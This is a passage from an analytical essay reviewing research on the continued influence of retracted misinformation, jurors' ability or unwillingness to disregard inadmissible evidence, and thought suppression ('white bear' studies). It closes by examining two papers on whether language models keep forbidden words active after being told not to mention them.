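| Chan and Albarracín, 2023, as corrected | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Once the two columns are separate, nobody is claiming that corrections do nothing. The meta-analyses still differ on persistence, which is seven to ten times as large in the first as in the third. Part of the difference may come from how strongly the claims had influenced people to begin with. In the 2017 meta-analysis, R, which is persistence divided by the effect of the original claims, is about a third. If the claims in other studies had shifted beliefs by only 0.3, the same R would leave a persistence of 0.1. Walter and Tukachinsky's average alone therefore can't show whether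 corrections worked well or the claims were weak.

Even the one-third figure is rough. Subtracting the 2017 correction effect from the effect of the original claims implies that a little over half of that original effect remained. The two methods would agree if the same people had provided data for all three comparisons, but many experiments measure only one or two of them.

### The dispute over science misinformation

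Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis reported that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding errors, that conclusion rested on an average d of 0.11 from 75 studies and 245 effects, which was not significantly different from zero. In October 2025, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average pooled two different things, the effects of corrections, counted as positive, and the persistence of misinformation, counted as negative.

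Simmons (2025) made the same objection a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4*. If a dieter wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, it would be wrong to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

A little algebra shows what an average of zero means here. If a claim originally has an effect E and a share R of it survives the correction, the correction effect is (1 − R)E and persistence is RE. Pooling them in equal numbers, with persistence counted as negative, gives

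$$\frac{(1-R)E - RE}{2} = \frac{E(1-2R)}{2}$$

The average equals zero when R, the fraction of a claim's influence that a correction removes, is 0.5, so a correction that removes half of the influence looks like a complete failure. A correction that does nothing gives a clearly negative average. By the same reasoning, the separate estimates of 0.39 and 0.34 give R ≈ 0.47, which suggests that corrections of scientific claims remove about half of the claims' influence. This figure is approximate because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects.

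Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling measurements of how well corrections work with measurements of how much misinformation persists. Most experiments measured only one of these effects, so pooling let them use more of the data for their main aim, which was to study what makes corrections succeed. They also found signs of opposite publication biases, which pooling helped balance. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave ineffective ones unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted.

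The argument about bias has some force, but it does not justify the conclusion about debunking. Even if two opposite biases cancel in an average, the average does not show how much corrections achieve or how much influence remains. The reply itself defines zero as a tie between correction and persistence, which readers could hardly have guessed from an abstract that calls debunking unsuccessful.

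Whether readers were misled is also disputed. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 later papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections of scientific claims have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and found six. The disagreement is not about arithmetic, because *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reran the data and code and reproduced the main results, though some of its additional checks found discrepancies.

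The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Later that month, the American Psychological Association published a consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). Its seven authors included Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors. The statement concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. Steblay and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about instructions to jurors.

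### What makes a correction work better

In their meta-analysis, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, when they fitted the audience's worldview, and when they came from whoever had made the false claim. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times before the correction, or when the correction was delayed.

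The familiarity explanation predicts the effect of repetition, and the value of a coherent correction fits the idea of a gap in the story. The finding about delay is harder to reconcile with the fire experiment in which an immediate retraction worked no better than a late one. But the late retraction came only a few pages after the claim, and a longer delay might matter more.

Chan and colleagues found in 2017 that false claims persisted more when people had come up with reasons to support them. This fits the idea that people can keep the conclusions they drew from a claim after it is retracted. For example, a person who has thought of three reasons why a warehouse owner might store paint carelessly still has those reasons after learning that the closet was empty.

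In the same meta-analysis, detailed corrections had larger effects than brief ones but were also associated with more persistence. Both can be true because the two estimates can come from different studies. Perhaps researchers wrote longer corrections for more convincing claims. These comparisons only correlate features of studies with their results, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the correction itself, as Johnson and Seifert's arson experiment did.

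### Warning people beforehand

A warning can also come before the claim. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) first told people that they might be misled. When the warning described the continued influence effect in detail, people relied less on information that was later retracted, but it still influenced them to some extent.

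*When warning succeeds* (Schul, 1993) found that people who had been warned about false information read more attentively, not less. Once something reminded them of the warning, they took longer over the information and behaved as if they were thinking up other accounts of what might have happened. If they were, a warning may work for much the same reason as the message about gasoline-soaked rags, except that readers have to supply the alternative themselves.

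Correcting misinformation after people have read it seems to work better than warning them beforehand. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that both reduced reliance on false claims, but that corrections were generally more effective. The literature review in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reaches a similar conclusion, at least for corrections that include an explanation. This makes sense, because a correction can name the false claim, while someone giving a warning may not yet know which claim will turn out to be false.

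### When it is reasonable to keep relying on a claim

Continued influence is an error only if the retraction deserves belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a closet held paint (odds of 1 to 4). An inspector then reports paint, and the reader thinks this report is nine times as likely if there was paint as if there wasn't. The odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. Then the owner, who hopes for an insurance payout, denies there was paint. The reader thinks this denial is only 1.5 times as likely if there was no paint as if there was. Dividing the odds by 1.5 gives 3 to 2, so the reader should still put the chance of paint at 60%.

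This reader's estimate hasn't returned to 20%, where it would be if they had never seen the report, and it shouldn't. If the inspector had withdrawn the report and the reader trusted the withdrawal as much as the original, the odds would have gone back to 1 to 4, which is 20%.

People do seem to reason like this. In 2010 Guillory and Geraci asked readers why they thought a retraction had been issued. Most assumed that it corrected an honest mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and those who did relied more on the original claim. In the same researchers' 2013 study, which used a story about a politician accused of taking a bribe, a retraction worked better when it came from a trustworthy source. The source's expertise made no difference, but this was an odd test of expertise because the "expert" sources included the accused politician.

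Ecker and Antonio repeated the test with clearer examples. In their first experiment, 53 students read short news stories, such as one in which officials shut off a town's water intake after pollution from a mine supposedly killed fish. A named person later denied that the mine was responsible, and the researchers varied who that was, from a biologist at the water department to an employee of the mine. Across two experiments, the source's trustworthiness again affected how well a retraction worked, while expertise made no difference. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect.

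Other findings on the sources of corrections are mixed. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people were more likely to believe a correction when its source had expertise or integrity. Expertise may matter more for scientific claims because an honest source can still be wrong if it doesn't know the subject. Walter and Tukachinsky, by contrast, found no significant effect of the correcting source's credibility.

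People may keep relying on a retracted claim because they reasonably doubt the retraction. If that explained every case, there would be no continued influence effect in the strict sense. O'Rear and Radvansky reported some evidence for this explanation in 2020, finding the effect only among people who did not believe the retraction. Ecker and Antonio disagree. In their experiments, people who doubted a retraction relied more on the original claim, but the claim had substantial influence even when people rated the retraction as highly credible.

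The fire story also counts against distrust as a full explanation, because the same investigator passed on the reports of paint and later reported that the closet was empty. Still, Ecker and Antonio's participants rated their belief in each retraction only after answering the reasoning questions, and they were shown the retraction again when they did. Those who found it credible then may not have had it in mind while reasoning.

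## When people can disregard evidence, and whether they want to

Readers who suspect a cover-up keep using a retracted claim on purpose, and jurors may do the same with an illegal recording. If people never tried to ignore the information, their use of it is not a failure of mental control, though psychologists long treated it as one.

*Inability* means the content changes a person's judgment even though the person tries to disregard it. *Unwillingness* means the person thinks the content is useful and uses it. Either can leave residual influence (R) above zero, so nobody can tell them apart from a conviction rate alone.

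The two explanations, inability and unwillingness, predict that different remedies would work. Unwilling jurors should respond to reasons for ignoring the evidence, especially a reason that makes it worthless. Jurors who are unable to ignore it are already trying, so reasons should help them little. Paying unwilling people to ignore the evidence should also work, provided they know what verdict they would have reached without it. A juror who struggles to ignore a confession should do worse when distracted and better with time to think, while distraction should make little difference to a juror who deliberately relies on the confession.

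### One recording, two reasons to exclude it

Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested the prediction about reasons. As Wistrich and colleagues describe the experiment, college students read a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak, except that some versions included a wiretap recording of him incriminating himself in a phone call to a friend. The judge admitted the recording for one group and told two others to disregard it, one group because it was made without a warrant and the other because his words were too hard to make out.

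| What students read | Voted guilty | R |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 24% | 0 |
| Recording, admitted | 79% | 1 |
| Recording, excluded as illegal | 55% | 0.56 |
| Recording, excluded as inaudible | 24% | 0 |

Students who read that the recording was inaudible convicted no more often than students who had never read about the recording. This suggests that people can disregard evidence at least sometimes. When the problem with the recording was only that it was illegal, more than half of its effect remained.

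An inaudible recording differs from an illegal one, though, because if nobody can make out the words, the man may never have confessed. This ruling therefore resembles a retraction more than an ordinary admonition. It worked surprisingly well for a retraction, given that R was about 0.83 in the warehouse fire experiment. One likely reason is that a reader who disregards the paint has no explanation for the fire, while a juror who disregards the recording can acquit. The measure may also matter, because a student could have remained slightly more suspicious of the man without voting to convict him, whereas Johnson and Seifert counted every answer that fitted the paint and gas.

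The evidence is mixed on whether giving jurors a legal reason helps them disregard evidence. Steblay and colleagues found less residual influence when judges explained their rulings, but Pickel reported in 1995 that mock jurors were better at ignoring evidence when the judge gave no explanation. In the wiretap experiment by Engel and colleagues, the constitutional explanation worked no better than a plain admonition. These conflicting results are consistent with jurors being unwilling to disregard evidence, because a legal reason may appeal to their respect for the law while also confirming that nothing is wrong with the evidence itself.

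### Asking people whether they want to ignore it

*Intentionally "biased"* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) makes the strongest case that people can be unwilling to disregard evidence. It starts from hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff, people who had learned the answer to a multiple-choice question overestimated how many others would choose it. Researchers usually assumed that they had tried to ignore the answer and failed.

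Dietvorst and Simonsohn gave people the answer to a question about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, then asked whether knowing it would help them predict the answers of people who did not know it. According to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019), 73% thought it would make their predictions more accurate, so most of them presumably saw no reason to ignore it.

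The second study was about the curse of knowledge, in which informed people misjudge what uninformed people think. In the original 1989 experiment, students who had seen companies' actual earnings estimated what people without those figures would expect. Dietvorst and Simonsohn told participants about two fictional people making such estimates, one of whom knew more about the company. Most participants expected the better-informed one to be more accurate.

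These participants may well have been right. Suppose half of people get a four-option question right and the rest divide evenly among the wrong options. Someone who knows the right answer can predict that 50% will choose it and about 17% will choose each of the others. Someone who has no idea of the answer can do no better than predict 25% for each. Knowing the answer therefore helps, even if people then rely on it too much. Using it is still a failure by the definition of disregarding applied to jurors, but an instruction to predict other people's answers doesn't clearly ask anyone to disregard anything.

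The third study addressed the possibility that people who want to use information would be unable to ignore it even if they tried. Participants had to predict how another person would answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers first asked participants whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, then randomly chose who would see it. Seeing the answer changed the predictions only of those who had said they would use it.

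This is the most persuasive of the four results, because participants stated their intentions before anything could have biased them. But if they divided as participants did in the first two studies, under a third declined to use the answer, and a small effect could go unnoticed in a group that size. Asking participants about their intentions may also have changed what they did. People who have just said they won't use an answer have a reason to be consistent, so the study may show only that people can ignore information after promising to, rather than whenever they like.

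The fourth study returned to Kassin and Sommers's murder trial with 571 participants. Again, more people voted guilty when the call was illegal than when it was unreliable. The researchers' summary, *Intentionally Biased* (2019), reports that people's wish to use the call accounted statistically for this difference. In another condition, guilty votes fell when the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without a warrant.

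The statistical part of this argument is weaker than the experimental part, because a juror whom the call had swayed involuntarily might afterwards say that they had wanted to use it. People like to think they had reasons for their verdicts. In the experimental part, the researchers controlled who received the explanation of warrantless searches. The explanation changed only the reasons for ignoring the call, so jurors must have been able to set aside at least part of the call's influence when given a good reason. Engel and colleagues' explanation may have failed because it told jurors that the wiretap had violated the defendant's rights without saying why anyone else should care.

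The summary goes further, saying that people generally can ignore information but don't want to. The fourth study shows only that persuasion reduced the call's impact, so some of the remaining impact could still be involuntary.

### Suspicion about motives

A juror may also discount evidence because of who introduced it. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?* describes two experiments by Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) that tested this. In one, mock jurors read incriminating newspaper coverage before the trial, and some also read an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives. In the other, the defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned why the prosecutor had brought it up. In both experiments, suspicious jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never encountered the material. Jurors who were told to disregard the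 material but were not made suspicious were still influenced by it when judging the defendant.

Unwillingness easily explains this result, since jurors who distrust a source have less reason to use its evidence. But a lawyer who attacks the prosecutor's motives is also arguing for the defence. That argument might have lowered guilty votes by about as much as the testimony raised them, so that the verdicts matched the baseline even though nobody disregarded the testimony. To rule this out, an experiment needs a group that hears the attack on the prosecutor's motives but not the testimony.

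A judge has to appear impartial, so this remedy has to come from one of the lawyers.

### A package of four interventions

*Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?*, by Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, tried to combine suspicion with other remedies. Participants read about a man charged with second-degree murder after a shooting in a bar fight. He claimed self-defence, and the physical evidence fitted both his account and the prosecution's. They also learned that he had an old conviction, which the judge told them to disregard.

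The first study had 322 participants and tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

- The defence lawyer suggested in closing that the prosecution had raised the old conviction because its case was weak.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- Participants committed themselves at the start to disregarding any inadmissible evidence.
- Participants gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

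The researchers tested all 16 combinations of the four additions. They report that the chance of a not-guilty vote rose from 48% with none to 60% with all four, and that only the combination of all four had a significant effect (p = .03).

The 48% figure is a mistake. In the researchers' statistical model, each addition counts as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and an interaction is the product of these numbers. The model's starting value, which corresponds to 48%, is therefore an average over all 16 groups. To get the estimate for a particular group, one has to add the separate effects of the four additions, the interactions of pairs and of threes, and the interaction of all four, in that order:

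$$\text{none: } -0.07 - 0.11 + 0.10 - 0.00 + 0.25 = 0.17$$

$$\text{all four: } -0.07 + 0.11 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.25 = 0.39$$

These log-odds correspond to 54% and 60%. Each group had about 20 people, so the improvement from none of the additions to all four is roughly one person's vote. People who received everything except the judge's explanation did better still, at about 65% by the same calculation.

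The researchers also misinterpret the significant interaction. The product of four numbers that are each +1 or −1 is positive when an even number of them are negative, so the 0.25 raises the estimate for groups with zero, two or four additions and lowers it for groups with one or three. Taken literally, the result means that an even number of interventions works better than an odd number, which no psychological theory predicts. The result is probably due to chance, because the researchers tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the effects were real, the probability of at least one reaching p < .05 would be about 54%.

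The second study, with 624 new participants, was a cleaner test because it compared just four groups.

| What participants read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No old conviction | 43.5% |
| Old conviction, no objection | 44.7% |
| Old conviction, plain admonition | 46.5% |
| Old conviction, admonition and all four additions | 37.2% |

The overall test found no significant differences among the groups (p = .37). The old conviction had raised guilty votes by only about one percentage point, so the package had little effect to remove. The package beat the plain admonition on a one-tailed test (p = .049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but the difference was not significant on the usual two-tailed test (p = .098).

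The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect in advance, so a one-tailed test is defensible. It is still weak support for the abstract's claim that people who received the package had significantly lower conviction rates "than comparison conditions" in both studies. In the second study, the package group did not differ significantly from people who heard about the conviction without objection, or from people who never heard about it, even on a one-tailed test. The article also says that people who received the plain admonition were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

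Even if the package lowers the conviction rate, it may not help anybody disregard the old conviction. People who received the package convicted less often than people who had never heard of the old conviction. This difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if a closing speech about the weakness of the prosecution's case persuaded some jurors to acquit. Like the suspicion experiments, this one lacked a group that received the intervention but had nothing to disregard.

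The researchers say their findings show early promise but that the interventions are not ready for use in courts, which is a fair assessment. A useful next step would be to test the package on evidence that actually sways people, such as a recorded confession.

### What unwillingness does not explain

The unwillingness account is weakest for information that people have no reason to want. Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Golding and Hauselt in which a student secretly working for the researchers told some participants something unflattering about a teaching assistant. Participants later rated how nice she was on a ten-point scale. Those who had heard the remark gave an average of 6.58, compared with 9.33 among those who had heard nothing bad about her.

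Some participants then heard the student say that she probably shouldn't have told them. They gave an average of 6.71, so R was about 0.95. Others heard that the student had mixed up the teaching assistant with somebody else. They gave an average of 8.09, so R was about 0.45. The large difference between the two groups fits unwillingness to disregard the gossip, because gossip is still informative when it is indiscreet but not when it is about the wrong person. But nearly half of the damage remained in the second group, even though nobody has a good reason to hold a stranger's behaviour against the teaching assistant.

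Some participants may have thought that the student was covering up an indiscretion. Such a suspicion is less plausible in an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, who asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The students later learned that the scores were bogus, but those with high scores still expected to do well on a real version of the task, and those with low scores expected to do badly. Many had apparently found explanations for their results. One student attributed her high score to her liking for the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. The student may not have noticed that this explanation depended on the bogus score.

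Sommers and Kassin found in 2001 that mock jurors who enjoy effortful thinking were especially likely to overcorrect for inadmissible testimony, going past the baseline set by jurors who never heard it. These jurors seem to have wanted to disregard the testimony, since they corrected for it, but misjudged how much it had affected them.

When people fail to disregard evidence despite an incentive, this does not necessarily show that they are unable to. Engel and colleagues offered people who knew of a confession 50 cents to match the verdict of jurors who did not, and the confession still influenced them. But most participants in Dietvorst and Simonsohn's first study thought that inside knowledge helps to predict what uninformed people will say, and someone who believes this might use the confession to try to win the bonus. Others may have been unwilling to acquit a man they knew to be guilty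 just to earn 50 cents. In a 1940 experiment with a stronger incentive, people threatened with electric shocks still made associations with colours that the experimenter had forbidden. That is good evidence that people cannot fully control what comes to mind, but a thought can come to mind without changing a verdict.

Verdicts may be easier to control than beliefs, as Kerwin and Shaffer's work with deliberating jurors suggested. A 1999 study by Fleming, Wegener and Petty, cited by Wistrich and colleagues, also suggests this. In that study, concern about unfair procedure could lead people to disregard information even if this made their judgments somewhat less accurate. Such jurors are willing to disregard the evidence and can keep it out of their verdicts, but not out of their beliefs.

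Both explanations, unwillingness and inability, are therefore needed. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to succeed in ignoring information when they don't need it for a sound decision or when something has destroyed its credibility, as unwillingness would predict. They also conclude that people do better when the information isn't vivid or emotional and when they aren't mentally overloaded, which suggests inability. When evidence is true and relevant, such as an illegally recorded confession, unwillingness probably accounts for much of the influence it still has after people are told to disregard it. Unwillingness explains much less of the influence a claim still has after people learn that it was simply wrong.

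### Unwillingness in a trained model

We can apply the distinction to a language model without deciding whether the model wants anything, by looking at what its training rewarded. Suppose developers train a model on exam questions and reward every correct answer. Some questions come with a note from an earlier student, and the notes are usually right. Using the notes leads to more correct answers, so the model learns to use them.

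Suppose a model has read a note, and a user later asks it to answer without relying on that note. If the answer still follows the note, the model resembles a juror who is unwilling to disregard an illegal recording and convicts because the recording is accurate. Training rewarded the model for using whatever predicts the right answer, and the note predicts it. A developer could reasonably expect a change in the reward to change this behaviour.

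A model would show a comparable inability if the notes still influenced its answers after training had rewarded it for ignoring them. Developers can record the model's answer without the note, then reward it for giving the same answer when the note is present. This avoids the ambiguity of the 50-cent bonus, because the reward doesn't depend on guessing what other people would say.

An easier test is to vary what the model reads about the notes, as Kassin and Sommers varied the judge's reason. If the model relies on notes because they predict correct answers, it should rely on them less after reading that someone wrote them at random than after reading that they are accurate but off limits. Equal reliance in both cases would suggest that the model cannot disregard the notes, although it might instead never have learned to use statements about a note's accuracy to decide how much weight to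 give it.

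## Whether trying to suppress an idea strengthens it

Trying to suppress an idea may make it more accessible, an effect psychologists call rebound. If so, a juror who sincerely wants to disregard a confession might fail because of the effort itself, and an admonition to disregard it could be counterproductive.

### The white bear

Research on rebound began with an experiment from 1987. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came into their heads. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. They then spent five minutes trying to think of a white bear. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order. The table shows the sum of the average numbers of bell rings and spoken mentions.

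| Group | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the thought first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Expressed the thought first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Students trying not to think of the bear still thought of it more than once a minute. These intrusions show that suppression was incomplete, but not that it backfired, because students who were trying to think of the bear did so far more often. The evidence for rebound is in the right-hand column, where students who had just suppressed the thought had it 22 times, compared with 16 times for students who had not. The students who had suppressed it also rang the bell more and more often during those five minutes, whereas bell-ringing declined in every other period.

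The researchers suspected that the students' distractions had become reminders. Someone trying not to think about the bear might look at a lamp, then at the door, and come to associate both with the bear. In a second experiment, students who had one particular thought to use as a distraction were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

Wegner later proposed a broader explanation, ironic process theory, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). The theory holds that a person suppresses a thought by deliberately searching for something else to think about, which takes effort, while an automatic process checks, with very little effort, whether the unwanted thought has returned. This automatic process has to stay sensitive to the same idea that the person wants to avoid.

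Normally the search succeeds, and the person thinks about other things. But a person who is tired, rushed or busy memorizing a number has less capacity for the search, while the monitor keeps running as before. *When the Antidote is the Poison* explains that the monitor's effects can then outweigh those of the search. The theory therefore predicts that suppression will backfire while people are doing it only if they are under mental load. After they stop, the thought should rebound whether or not they were under load.

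### What the meta-analyses found

*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), a meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, found a "small to moderate" rebound after suppression. The size of the rebound depended on what people were suppressing and how researchers counted the thoughts. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, the meta-analysis covered 28 studies, and people had the thoughts less often while they were suppressing them.

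*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) covered 31 studies and separated those with mental load from those without, which the meta-analysis described above and a later one from 2012 had not done. In the table, a positive d means that the thought came to mind more often or more easily for people who had suppressed it than for people who had concentrated on it.

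| When researchers measured the thought | Number of effects | d |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | 0.34 |
| After suppression | 41 | 0.19 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since suppression worked well without load and backfired under it. Rebound after suppression was small, and was not statistically significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn that this correction can be unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

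The result under load also needs caution because it comes from only seven effects, and most of the studies behind them used indirect measures such as reaction times. The one study that did not find the effect under load asked people to report their own thoughts. Either the load or the type of measure could therefore explain why these studies differ from the rest. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (Mamat, Levy and Bayley, 2024) adds that the load tasks often made people switch between activities. Switching could interrupt suppression before it had time to work, even if no monitor exists.

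The comparison group matters even more. Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared suppression with deliberate concentration, and load makes concentrating harder too. Suppose that people with nothing else to do have a thought twice while suppressing it and ten times while concentrating on it. Under load, the suppressors might have it five times and the concentrators four times. Suppression then looks worse than concentration, partly because the concentrators failed at their own task. A court instead needs to know whether an instruction to disregard evidence makes jurors think about it more than no instruction would.

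Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviews the whole literature and doubts that rebound exists. In the 2001 meta-analysis, 18% of the results showed the opposite of rebound, as did 46% in the 2020 meta-analysis. If rebound were reliable and about as large as the average result, fewer results should be reversed.

Results from think/no-think experiments point away from rebound. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. They later remember the suppressed words less well than words they learned but never had to suppress. According to Niczyporuk, two meta-analyses confirm this effect in healthy people, and it replicates more consistently than rebound does. A large replication across several laboratories is under way.

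Suppression doesn't seem to do much harm in the long run, either. In a 2023 study, *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson trained people to suppress their fears and tested them again three months later. By then, the effect of suppression on memory had faded but not reversed, and people remembered the suppressed fears about as well as fears they had not practised suppressing.

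White bear instructions name the forbidden idea, while think/no-think instructions refer to it only through the paired word. A person told not to think of a white bear has to remember the bear to follow the instruction. This difference in wording is especially relevant to courts, because a judge who says "disregard the defendant's confession" names the forbidden idea, while one who says "disregard the witness's last answer" does not.

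### Whether rebound explains jurors' failures

Rebound after suppression hardly applies to a verdict. In the original experiment, the rebound appeared when the researchers told students to start thinking about the bear, whereas jurors vote while the judge's instruction is still in force.

The effect under load is more relevant, because jurors have a lot to keep track of during a trial. A juror who takes "disregard" to mean "don't think about it" might well find the confession coming to mind more often. But the white bear studies measured how often or how readily people thought of something, and a juror can think about a confession often without giving it any weight.

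Instructions to disregard evidence typically succeed in part, as they did with the wiretapped confession. If rebound were the main problem, they should usually backfire, giving a residual influence (R) above 1. Rebound also cannot explain why Kassin and Sommers's mock jurors disregarded the recording when the judge called it inaudible but not when the judge called it illegal, since both groups had the same thing to suppress.

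Reactance, the urge to resist a restriction, could also account for some of the white bear results. Wegner's team argued against this because an order to think about the bear restricts people just as much as an order not to, yet it did not produce a matching effect. *Taming the white bear* gives reactance more weight. In one of its studies, 171 students tried not to think of a white bear, and some were also told to feel free to think of one if they needed to. It concludes that reducing the pressure on people makes suppression more effective. If so, a judge might do better to explain what jurors should base their verdict on than to forbid them to think about something.

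Rebound may still help explain why telling jurors to disregard evidence occasionally backfires, particularly when they are overloaded. But it doesn't explain well the much more common finding that the evidence keeps some of its influence.

### Distance from the forbidden word

A language model has to read the word "sheep" to process the instruction "do not mention sheep". Two papers have studied whether this makes the model more likely to mention sheep. They use the same metaphor but measure different things.

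Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, built about 5,000 prompts, each with a topic and an instruction not to use a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt contained a request for a text about farm animals, an instruction not to mention sheep, and then a statement that people often raise cows and pigs for food. The added text was material related to the topic, grammatical filler or repetition. The team then measured the probability that the model assigned to the forbidden word as the next word.

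They measured rebound by comparing this probability with its average after the longest added texts:

$$\text{rebound} = \log_2 p(\text{word after this text}) - \text{average } \log_2 p(\text{word after the longest texts})$$

The idea was that the instruction would have worn off by then, revealing how likely the word was without it. By this measure, most of the nine models showed rebound soon after the instruction. But models are generally more likely to use a word they have just read, forbidden or not, so the measure can indicate rebound even when the instruction is working.

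Suppose a model gives "sheep" a probability of 8% right after "do not mention sheep" and 1% after a thousand more tokens (the numbers are invented). The formula gives a rebound of 3 bits, because 8% is 1% doubled three times. Suppose also that the probability would have been 16% if the prompt had said "my neighbour keeps sheep" instead. The prohibition then halves the probability compared with an ordinary mention, but the formula still gives a rebound of 3 bits.

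Mann and colleagues also define a comparison with prompts that omit the instruction, but they report their main results with the first measure. Even this comparison would not be enough to show that suppressing an idea strengthens it, because omitting "do not mention sheep" also removes the word "sheep". A proper test needs a third kind of prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

In the paper's detailed results, rebound weakens as the added texts get longer. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and type of text, it had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts, and the other combination showed no rebound at all. The abstract instead says that rebound intensifies with longer texts, as one would expect if they worked like mental load. It also says that text related to the topic produced the strongest rebound, though measured by total rebound this was true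 of only five of the nine models. Where it did happen, the likely reason is that a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a plausible next word even if nobody has forbidden it.

The team also switched off attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Some heads, mostly in the middle layers, made the forbidden word more likely, and others made it less likely. This looks a little like Wegner's monitor competing with the search for distractions, but language models often repeat words from their context, and heads that copy such words would produce the same result.

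### Forbidden, mentioned or absent

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to the necessary comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added one of several instructions to each. They counted how often the answers named the idea and measured how close the answers were to it in meaning.

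| Added instruction | Answers naming the idea | Similarity to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include a white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

Forbidding an idea left the models' answers slightly closer to it than giving no instruction (d = 0.23). This shift was about a tenth as large as the one produced by asking for the idea. The paper interprets it as the forbidden idea leaking into the text. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

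The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of successful suppression than they look, because the researchers excluded answers that named a forbidden idea from their analyses of suppression. Only 375 of the 408 answers to "do not mention" remain. If the other 33 all named the idea, the true rate was about 8%, hardly lower than the 10% with no instruction. The exclusion may also have made the leak look smaller, because the researchers kept such answers in the other conditions.

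On the other hand, the model's answers were even closer to the white bear when it had to avoid *flowers*. Adding any prohibition may change how the model writes, so the small shift may not be specific to the forbidden idea. The exclusions could also explain some of this difference, so the similarity scores are weak evidence either way.

The results from inside the model are much clearer. The researchers trained probes to detect each idea in the model's internal activity and gave them prompts in which the idea was mentioned, forbidden or absent. Halfway through the model, the average scores were 0.90 when the prompt asked for the idea, 0.83 when it forbade the idea and 0.26 when it left the idea out. Most of the other comparisons gave the same order:

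$$\text{mentioned} > \text{forbidden} \gg \text{absent}$$

This order shows persistence, meaning that the idea remains detectable after the instruction to avoid it. Rebound in the strict sense would require that forbidding an idea make it more active than mentioning it does. The large gap between "forbidden" and "absent" can't show rebound, because only the "forbidden" prompt contains the idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept this and describe their result as persistence.

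In a few places, forbidden ideas scored higher than requested ones. In an early layer, for example, a probe that read only the last token scored 0.67 for forbidden ideas and 0.37 for requested ones. The wording of the prompts may explain this, since "Do not mention white bear" ends with the idea while "Include white bear in the description" does not.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Mann and colleagues kept the prohibition and varied how far back it appeared, while Ramnauth and Scassellati varied the instruction itself. Both sets of results would be expected if a word stays active after a model reads it, especially soon afterwards, and a prohibition weakens that activation somewhat.

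Neither paper compares a prohibition with a neutral mention, such as "a visitor once saw a white bear here". Asking a model to include the bear favors keeping the idea active, just as Wegner's comparison group had a reason to think about the bear. A prohibition might strengthen or weaken an idea compared with a neutral mention.

### Whether the lesson transfers

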